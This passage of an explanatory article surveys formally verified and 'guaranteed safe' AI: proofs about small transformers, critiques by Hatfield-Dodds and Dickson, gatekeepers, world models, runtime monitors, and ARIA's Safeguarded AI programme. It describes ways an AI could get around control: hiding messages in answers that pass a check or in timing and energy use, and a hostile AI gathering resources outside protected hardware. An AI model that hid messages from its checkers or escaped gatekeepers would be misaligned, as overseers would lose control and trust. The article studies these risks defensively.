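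Gross and colleagues found that the transformers all used much the same method. Each transformer gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it in value, so the largest number gets most of the attention. The transformer then copies whatever it attends to. The order of the list has little effect.

A proof in this study has two parts. One is a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from a transformer's weights. The other is a general argument that the bound can never exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. The length of the proof is roughly the number of arithmetic operations the program performs. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, including these:

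| Strategy | Operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the transformer on every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Check only pairs, with careful bounds | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Check only pairs, with simpler bounds | 2 million | 34.9% |

The first strategy requires no understanding, but there are 64⁴, or about 17 million, lists of four numbers, and each extra number multiplies that by 64. Four was the longest list for which the researchers could feasibly use this strategy.

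The second strategy uses the fact that attention averages the contributions of different positions. The program can cover the list 5, 40, 12, 7 by checking simpler lists with the same maximum and last number and at most one other value, such as 5, 40, 5, 7 and 12, 40, 12, 7. If the transformer is right on all of these, it is also right on the original. The program also calculates the main parts of the transformer once and reuses the results, which makes the proof about four million times shorter than running every list. The bound drops because the program counts a list as wrong whenever one of the simpler checks fails.

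The shortest proofs use only two numbers at a time and assume the worst case for the rest. As with interval bounds, this can give a poor bound because two terms may depend on the same number. Gross and colleagues reduced the problem by moving the average effect of the shared number into one term, which leaves less to bound separately. This change accounts for the difference between the last two rows of the table.

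At a given length, proofs were tighter for transformers that matched the researchers' simplified description more closely, so the bound is a useful test of an explanation. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that several popular interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations even of networks with random weights. This can't happen with a valid proof of high accuracy, because a random network isn't accurate.

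The greatest obstacle to shorter proofs was noise. The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices, and the result follows a simple pattern with small deviations. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the error bound became orders of magnitude larger than the real error, and the proof established nothing useful. For example, suppose that 100 parts of a network each add an error of +1 or −1 at random. The total is usually around 10 in either direction, but a proof has to allow for 100 unless it can show why the errors cancel.

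Gross and colleagues suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. This would be a serious problem for models with many layers. They suggest that future work might estimate typical errors heuristically, but such an estimate would not be a proof.

The theorems also concern only average accuracy. A transformer that is right on 99.92% of lists is still wrong on about 13,000 of them, and an overseer may care about a single disastrous answer. The method allows any scoring rule, so one could in principle bound how often a model does something harmful, if someone can define harm formally.

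### Understanding larger models

The extraction step needs this kind of understanding for models much larger than these transformers, and two leading research teams have moved away from that goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had shifted from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test on current models. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, described a case where a simple way of steering a Claude model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods.

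Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had long aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. This has proven difficult, and the team now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It changed focus partly because the work is urgent. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. Inspecting a model's internal activity can help investigators, but it doesn't give them a complete explanation, let alone a proof.

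These are decisions about priorities and don't show that full understanding is impossible. Some recent results are encouraging. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes findings by the company Goodfire that individual neurons in transformers are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one test, removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

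That helps anyone who wants to explain what a model usually does. But a proof that ignores the weak activations would have to bound their combined effect on every input it covers, because a small average increase in error is compatible with a large change on a few inputs. Gross and colleagues had trouble establishing such a bound.

### The DNA example

The best-known criticism of the plan is *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by Hatfield-Dodds, the developer of Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing Python programs. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and wants it to be one of several approaches to AI safety, but thinks some of its advocates claim far too much.

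The first objection is that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Omohundro largely agrees about transformers, and proposes putting a gatekeeper between the model and the world. The model may compute anything, but it must submit each proposed solution with a proof that the solution meets the specification, and the gatekeeper checks the proof before letting the solution take effect. The 2023 paper already allowed for this, alongside its more ambitious plan to replace the networks.

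A gatekeeper avoids the extraction problem, but its specification has to cover what each action does to the world. Hatfield-Dodds's second objection, illustrated with DNA synthesis, is that people don't know enough about the world to write such a specification. Tegmark and Omohundro had imagined AI systems that would design biological material only if it was "provably safe for humans", and synthesis machines that would not operate without a proof of safety.

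Hatfield-Dodds replied that this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Scientists don't know what all the DNA in the human body is, and recently found genetic material in the gut whose function they don't understand. A proof would also have to account for the quantum chemistry of how molecules interact. A formal world model doesn't remove the difficulty, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort identifying specific threats and asking directly whether they are likely.

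Omohundro answered that a biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the machine would have to prove only that it makes nothing else. He said that he and Tegmark never meant a machine to work out which sequences are safe.

This version is far more realistic, because a short program can check whether a sequence is on a list. But it guarantees much less than the paper's wording suggests, so Hatfield-Dodds's reading was fair. The theorem would establish only that the machine makes no sequence outside the list, and the claim that the listed sequences are harmless would rest on the board's judgment. The machine would also reject every new sequence, including those for new medicines, until the board had approved it.

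Omohundro is more optimistic about modeling the physical world in general. He argues that engineers already handle its complexity with simplified models and design rules, and that physicists know the fundamental laws behind everyday phenomena. But the consequences of those laws can be hard to calculate, and engineers often rely on measurements when they can't derive the answer.

Even a world made entirely of software can be hard to specify. In the discussion with Omohundro, one commenter imagined a program that sends ordinary requests to somebody else's database and happens to trigger an unknown bug. Proving that the program never does this would require a description of every system it might contact, including bugs nobody has found yet. A gatekeeper could instead allow contact only with a few verified systems, but that would make the program less useful.

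### Competition and enforcement

Hatfield-Dodds's third objection is to building verified tools in place of generally capable AI. Handwritten or extracted software probably won't match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best, so some people will keep using neural networks, and somebody will still have to deal with the risks. A user can also turn a tool into an agent with a simple loop that repeatedly asks it for the best next action and sends the answers to a robot.

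Omohundro replies that his approach doesn't require giving up machine learning. People could give a powerful AI formally stated problems and accept only solutions that come with proofs. Provable restrictions on hardware would stop anyone from turning the AI into an uncontrolled agent.

This makes the guarantee depend on how much of the world's hardware checks proofs. A proof-checking processor can block an uncertified program, but the same program will run on the ordinary processors people already own. Omohundro acknowledges that small models running on phones may become powerful enough to cause harm, and that a hostile AI could hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure. He considers the period before all AI systems run on such infrastructure the most dangerous, and he says he doesn't yet understand its dynamics well.

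## Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

Omohundro wants to place a gatekeeper between a powerful AI and the world, and the gatekeeper needs a way to predict what each action would do. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Omohundro and others described a family of designs, called "guaranteed safe AI", that include an explicit world model for this purpose. The guarantees these designs offer may be bounds on the probability of harm instead of proofs that harm is impossible. Dalrymple also became the first director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British research programme meant to put the idea into practice.

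### World model, specification and verifier

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (Ammann, 2025) describes a gatekeeper made up of a verifier, a safety specification and a world model. The verifier checks each of the AI's outputs against the specification, using the world model to work out what the output would cause.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade the options for each part by how rigorous they are. A world model might be a neural network that predicts outcomes in a way nobody can follow. A model that human experts can read and check is better, and one that has been proved to be a sound simplification of the laws of physics is better still. A specification can be a set of rules in ordinary language or an exact statement of which states the system must avoid.

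For verifiers, the scale starts with no guarantee at all and goes up through testing to proof. Ammann distinguishes three kinds of proof:

- A yes-or-no proof might establish that two subsystems never operate at the same time.
- A proof of a sound bound might establish that a temperature has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C. This is level 8 or 9 on the scale.
- A proof of convergence establishes that a calculation would reach a correct bound if it ran for long enough. This is level 6 or 7. When the calculation actually stops, its estimate may still be wrong, for instance because it has missed a rare kind of accident.

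### One command to a power grid

Ammann considers electrical grids among the most suitable applications. Suppose a power line can safely carry 100 megawatts (MW), and an AI proposes to reroute electricity so that the line carries about 85 MW for the next 15 minutes. The specification allows at most a 1% probability of an overload during that time.

Let X be the highest load on the line in those 15 minutes. The world model doesn't predict X exactly, or even give it a single probability distribution. It states only that the mean of X is at most 85 MW and that its standard deviation, a measure of how widely it varies, is at most 1.5 MW. The model is a sound overapproximation if the real distribution is one of the many that fit this description. A standard result called Cantelli's inequality then gives

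> P(X ≥ 100) ≤ 1.5² / (1.5² + 15²) ≈ 0.0099,

where 15 is the gap in megawatts between the mean and the limit. The bound is just under 1%, so the gatekeeper lets the command through. If the standard deviation could be as high as 2 MW, the bound would be about 1.7% and the gatekeeper would refuse.

This bound is extremely cautious. If X followed a normal distribution (a bell curve) with the same mean and standard deviation, the chance of an overload would be less than one in 10²³. The proof has to cover every distribution that fits the description, including very unusual ones, so the gatekeeper will refuse many harmless commands. Engineers could get a much tighter bound by assuming X is normally distributed, but the guarantee might then fail if storms or heat waves made extreme loads more common than in a normal distribution.

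### Short horizons and a backup controller

This check requires no proof about the AI that suggested the command. Ammann largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, but replies that the guarantees concern the world model. Like the hardware in Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the gatekeeper can refuse anything it can't verify. If commands must come too quickly to check one by one, the AI can submit a policy, such as a small control program, and the verifier must then check everything the policy might do.

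Guarantees are harder to give over longer periods. A day contains 96 periods of 15 minutes, so if each carries a risk of up to 1%, the bound for the whole day is 96%. To keep the daily risk to 1%, the limit for each period would have to be about 1 in 9,600. Cantelli's inequality would then require a gap of 147 MW between the mean and the limit, which is more than the line can carry. With a normal distribution, 5.6 MW would be enough.

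Andrew Dickson, who criticized the framework in 2024, expected guarantees to cover only short periods at best. Ammann answers that short guarantees can still be useful. Operators can approve a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved it again.

Ammann also describes the black-box simplex architecture, which has an advanced controller and a simple backup. The verifier only has to show that the backup can still keep the system safe after the advanced controller's next move, not that the advanced controller will always be safe. Suppose the advanced controller can raise the load on the line by at most 5 MW in one step. When the backup takes over, the load may rise by up to 2 MW during the first step and then falls.

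1. The backup can keep the load within 100 MW if it takes over at 98 MW or less.
2. The advanced controller may therefore act whenever the load is at most 93 MW, because the load will be at most 98 MW afterwards.
3. Whenever the load is above 93 MW, the backup takes over until it has fallen to 93 MW again.

Although each check covers only the next two steps, it follows by induction that the line never overloads if the load starts at 93 MW or less.

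For systems with a suitable backup, this answers the objection about short horizons. The guarantee still depends on the figures of 5 and 2 MW being right at every step and on the fallback working. A power grid has a fallback because its operator can cut off some customers for an hour, but no backup controller can take back instructions for making a weapon once an AI has published them.

### Messages hidden in safe answers

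An AI could also hide a message in an answer that passes the check. If there are 1,024 equally safe schedules for a power station, the AI's choice among them can carry ten bits of information, perhaps to another AI. Ammann suggests requiring a proof that the proposed answer is the only correct one. The AI can then only give that answer or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit.

Many practical problems have more than one acceptable solution. The specification could single one out, for example by asking for the cheapest schedule and breaking ties alphabetically. But proving that no schedule is cheaper can be far harder than proving that one is safe. Ammann would also accept a weaker rule that limits how much information the AI's choice of solution can carry. One commenter on Ammann's reply noted that the AI could still send information through its response time or energy use. Another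 asked what fraction of economically valuable work could meet such strict conditions.

### Guarantees about a model

Dickson's central objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Dickson points out that this gave them assurance about bugs in the software but not about the landing, and that a defective transistor could still have made the software fail.

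Ammann agrees that the guarantees are about a model and that no model is perfect, but argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can put an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature without predicting its exact value. A guarantee based on that model holds as long as the real temperature stays below 50.

This is a good answer to the complaint that every model simplifies. But somebody still has to establish that the real temperature will stay below 50. One could derive that from a more detailed model, but then the same question arises about the detailed model, and at some point the evidence has to come from measurement. Let ε be the proved bound on the probability of harm if the world model is sound, and let δ be the probability that it isn't. Then

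> P(harm) ≤ ε + δ.

The proof establishes ε but nothing about δ. If there is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, lowering ε from one in a thousand to one in a billion makes little difference.

Ammann's protein example shows how easily a model can leave something out. Dickson had argued that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating an entire human body for years. Ammann replies that to guarantee that a virus can't infect anyone, it is enough to compare each of its proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and show that no pair lets the virus in. Each comparison would require modeling only a tiny patch of cell membrane. The test would also rule out some useful gene therapies, which is acceptable for an overapproximation.

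The simplification makes the problem much smaller, but it is sound only if viruses cannot enter cells any other way. Influenza viruses attach to sialic acid, a sugar on the surface of cells, so a model that included the proteins without their sugars could wrongly classify these viruses as safe. Biologists could add the sugars, but they would need evidence that the longer list was complete. A DNA sequence can also be dangerous without producing a virus, for example by encoding a toxin. Dickson's objection therefore now applies to the list of ways a sequence can cause harm rather than to the simulation. Ammann calls the scheme illustrative and accepts that it is beyond current capabilities.

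### Watching for a wrong model

Ammann's other protection against a wrong model is a runtime monitor, which compares what happens with what the model allows. If the load on the power line varied more than the model allows, the monitor would switch control to the backup. Ammann suggests such a monitor for a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation. The soft rubber on the bat was the hardest part to model, and the researchers approximated it with three extra springs. This approximation was good enough for the robot to beat most people, although nobody had proved a limit on its error.

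In a comment on Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds called monitoring an excellent idea but wrote that it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". However, the proof guarantees safety only if the model is sound, and the monitor checks for signs that it isn't.

A monitor can detect only what its sensors measure, and it helps only if the backup has time to act. The simplex calculation assumes that the load rises by at most 5 MW per step. If the load is at 93 MW and rises by 10 MW in one step, the monitor will detect the error, but the line will already be overloaded.

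### Incomplete measurements

Dickson also argues that a formal model would need detailed data about the starting state of the world. To show how hard such data is to get, Dickson cites a project in which Google researchers mapped about a millionth of a human brain, producing 1.4 petabytes of data.

Ammann replies that complete data would be critical only for a model that made exact predictions. An overapproximation can start from ranges. In the grid example, every load up to 93 MW leads to the same decision, so it doesn't matter whether the load is 80 or 81 MW. This answers Dickson's objection for systems in which small differences stay small.

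In chaotic systems, small differences grow. Suppose a measurement is accurate to within 0.1 units and the possible error doubles every hour. After ten hours the error could be more than 100 units, and a sound model would have to allow for that whole range. Ammann accepts this limit and recommends the approach for areas that scientists understand well and that chaotic dynamics don't dominate. This excludes problems that depend on what particular individuals do. It also excludes chatbots, because Ammann sees no tractable way to specify safety for ordinary language.

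### The lack of a precedent

Dickson argues that if proofs about physical behavior were practical, somebody would already have produced them, since a drone that provably couldn't harm anyone would be very valuable. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars, where lives are at stake, but they still don't sell cars with a proof against crashing.

Ammann names aviation, railways and autonomous vehicles as areas with current or near-future applications. But engineers there use formal methods mainly on software and simplified models, and Dickson accepts that this is useful. Ammann argues more directly that Dickson sets the standard too high, because the framework doesn't promise complete safety and many guarantees fall between a rough estimate and certainty, such as the 1% bound for the power line. That is a fair reading of the framework, but it doesn't supply the missing example, because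 even a 1% bound on a physical system's behavior requires a world model that somebody has shown to be sound.

Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the framework took shape and declined co-authorship, called it "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair because the framework was less than a year old. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates use well-understood, closed areas to argue that guarantees are feasible, but powerful AI in general to argue that they are necessary.

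Ammann partly answers that complaint by limiting the goal. The framework is for AI systems that may be too dangerous to interact with directly but aren't capable enough to discover and exploit new laws of physics just by computing. It would contain such systems and get useful work from them without changing their aims. Ammann hopes that many narrow applications, especially in critical infrastructure, would together make society much harder to attack. This goal is reasonable, but it doesn't protect people who use a powerful AI for general conversation or research.

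Dickson made two further objections. One is that AI will help with proofs but not soon enough with modeling and specification, which come first and are harder. AI systems wrote millions of lines of proof in 2026, which supports the first half of that prediction. Those proofs were about programs, whose behavior people already knew how to describe formally, so they provide much less evidence about modeling a power grid or a cell. Ammann expects AI assistants to draft world models and look for surprising consequences, while people check the results.

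The other objection is that a buyer can't tell whether a machine is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which could link a proof to a device, but the buyer would then have to trust the hardware and its manufacturer.

### ARIA's original plan

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public body that funds ambitious research, published the original plan for Safeguarded AI in early 2024. Dalrymple directed the programme, and Ammann helped run it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists the original plan's three technical areas in its archive of funding calls.

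Teams in the first area would develop languages and software for world models, specifications and proofs. A single non-profit organization in the second would receive £18 million to develop the machine learning for a general-purpose gatekeeper. Teams in the third would use the gatekeeper in areas such as energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists £5.4 million for the first phase of these applications and £8.4 million for a second. In the first phase, teams would gather requirements and data and set up benchmarks.

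ARIA also hoped that successful demonstrations from the programme would help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers.

### The change of direction

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the £18 million machine-learning phase shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the leading AI models had been improving faster than expected for a year. Many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop now seemed likely to appear soon anyway, and Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win the funding. ARIA moved the money to the first area, the tools.

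The 2026 proofs about existing software suggest that this decision was sound with respect to writing proofs. But the cancelled phase was also meant to produce the general-purpose gatekeeper, which needs world models as well as proofs.

In the first half of 2026, ARIA also dropped the second phase of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original aim was to demonstrate a much safer way of giving people access to AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA had assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that progress had proved this assumption false. This is a serious setback for the original strategy, because a gatekeeper protects only against systems that have to pass through it. Omohundro faces much the same difficulty with programs running on ordinary processors.

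In April, ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) reported that Dalrymple had handed over leadership of the programme to Ammann after almost three years and become a technical adviser. ARIA appoints its directors for limited terms and presented the handover as part of that model. By late November 2026, ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* described Ammann as the programme's former director.

### The 2026 thesis

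Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), sets out a plan through the end of 2027. Its second reason for the new direction is that a timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient by helping large numbers of AI agents produce verified software and, later, verified control systems.

There are now two technical areas, tools and applications. The work on tools has four parts:

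- mathematical languages that can describe many kinds of systems, including those that mix software, physical processes and chance
- a database in which AI agents can work in parallel, and which accepts a theorem only with a valid proof
- ways for people to direct the agents and check specifications and assumptions
- research on who should decide which risks are acceptable, and on how one organization can rely on another's proofs

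The research on relying on another organization's proofs addresses Dickson's question of whether a proof belongs to a particular system. The thesis treats that question as still open.

The tools are also meant to handle certificates that AI systems find by training a neural network. One kind, called a supermartingale, can bound the probability that a system ever reaches an unsafe state. It is a function V that assigns a non-negative number to each state. V must be at least 1 in every unsafe state, and from any state, its expected value after the next step must be no higher than its current value. The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

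Suppose the backup controller takes over the power line at 90 MW and keeps control until the load is back to 60 MW. Each minute, the load rises by 1 MW with a probability p of at most 1/3, and otherwise falls by 1 MW. For a load of x, let V(x) = 2^(x − 100), which is 1 at the limit of 100 MW. A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so its expected value after one minute is

> 2p · V(x) + ½(1 − p) · V(x) = (½ + 3p/2) · V(x) ≤ V(x).

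The probability that the load reaches 100 MW before returning to 60 is therefore at most V(90) = 2⁻¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Finding a suitable V for a real grid could be very hard, but as in Necula's scheme, an untrusted AI can do the search. The limit of 1/3 comes from the world model, so the certificate no longer guarantees this bound if the load rises more often than that.

### Working systems and plans

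The strongest evidence from a real machine comes from HACMS, a project of the US defense research agency DARPA that predates the programme. Researchers put verified components, such as the seL4 kernel, on vehicles including a helicopter with people aboard. According to Ammann's thesis, these components withstood sustained attack by a red team. The result supports ARIA's turn to cybersecurity because it shows that verified software can protect a physical system from hackers, but the researchers did not prove that the helicopter would fly safely.

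The Safeguarded AI application that ARIA features on its website concerns the supply of medicines. The team, led by two executives of the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, then built mathematical models of the processes and identified promising uses for guaranteed AI. The team is working with companies to build and test such systems, but ARIA has reported no deployed system that makes supply decisions under a proved bound.

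The cybersecurity work is at an earlier stage. In 2025 Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a formally verified firewall for the connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now make over the internet. ARIA has since invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, while a separate red team attacks the results. According to Innovate UK Business Connect, the funding is £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team. In November 2026 ARIA had not yet announced the winners of the first round.

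Testing guaranteed safe AI as Dalrymple and colleagues described it would require an advanced AI controlling a physical system, a world model with evidence that it is sound, a verified bound on the probability of harm, a monitor and a backup. This combination is still a design. The 2026 thesis includes a system of this kind, with a main controller, a monitor and a backup, among the applications that ARIA hopes to reach once the tools have matured.
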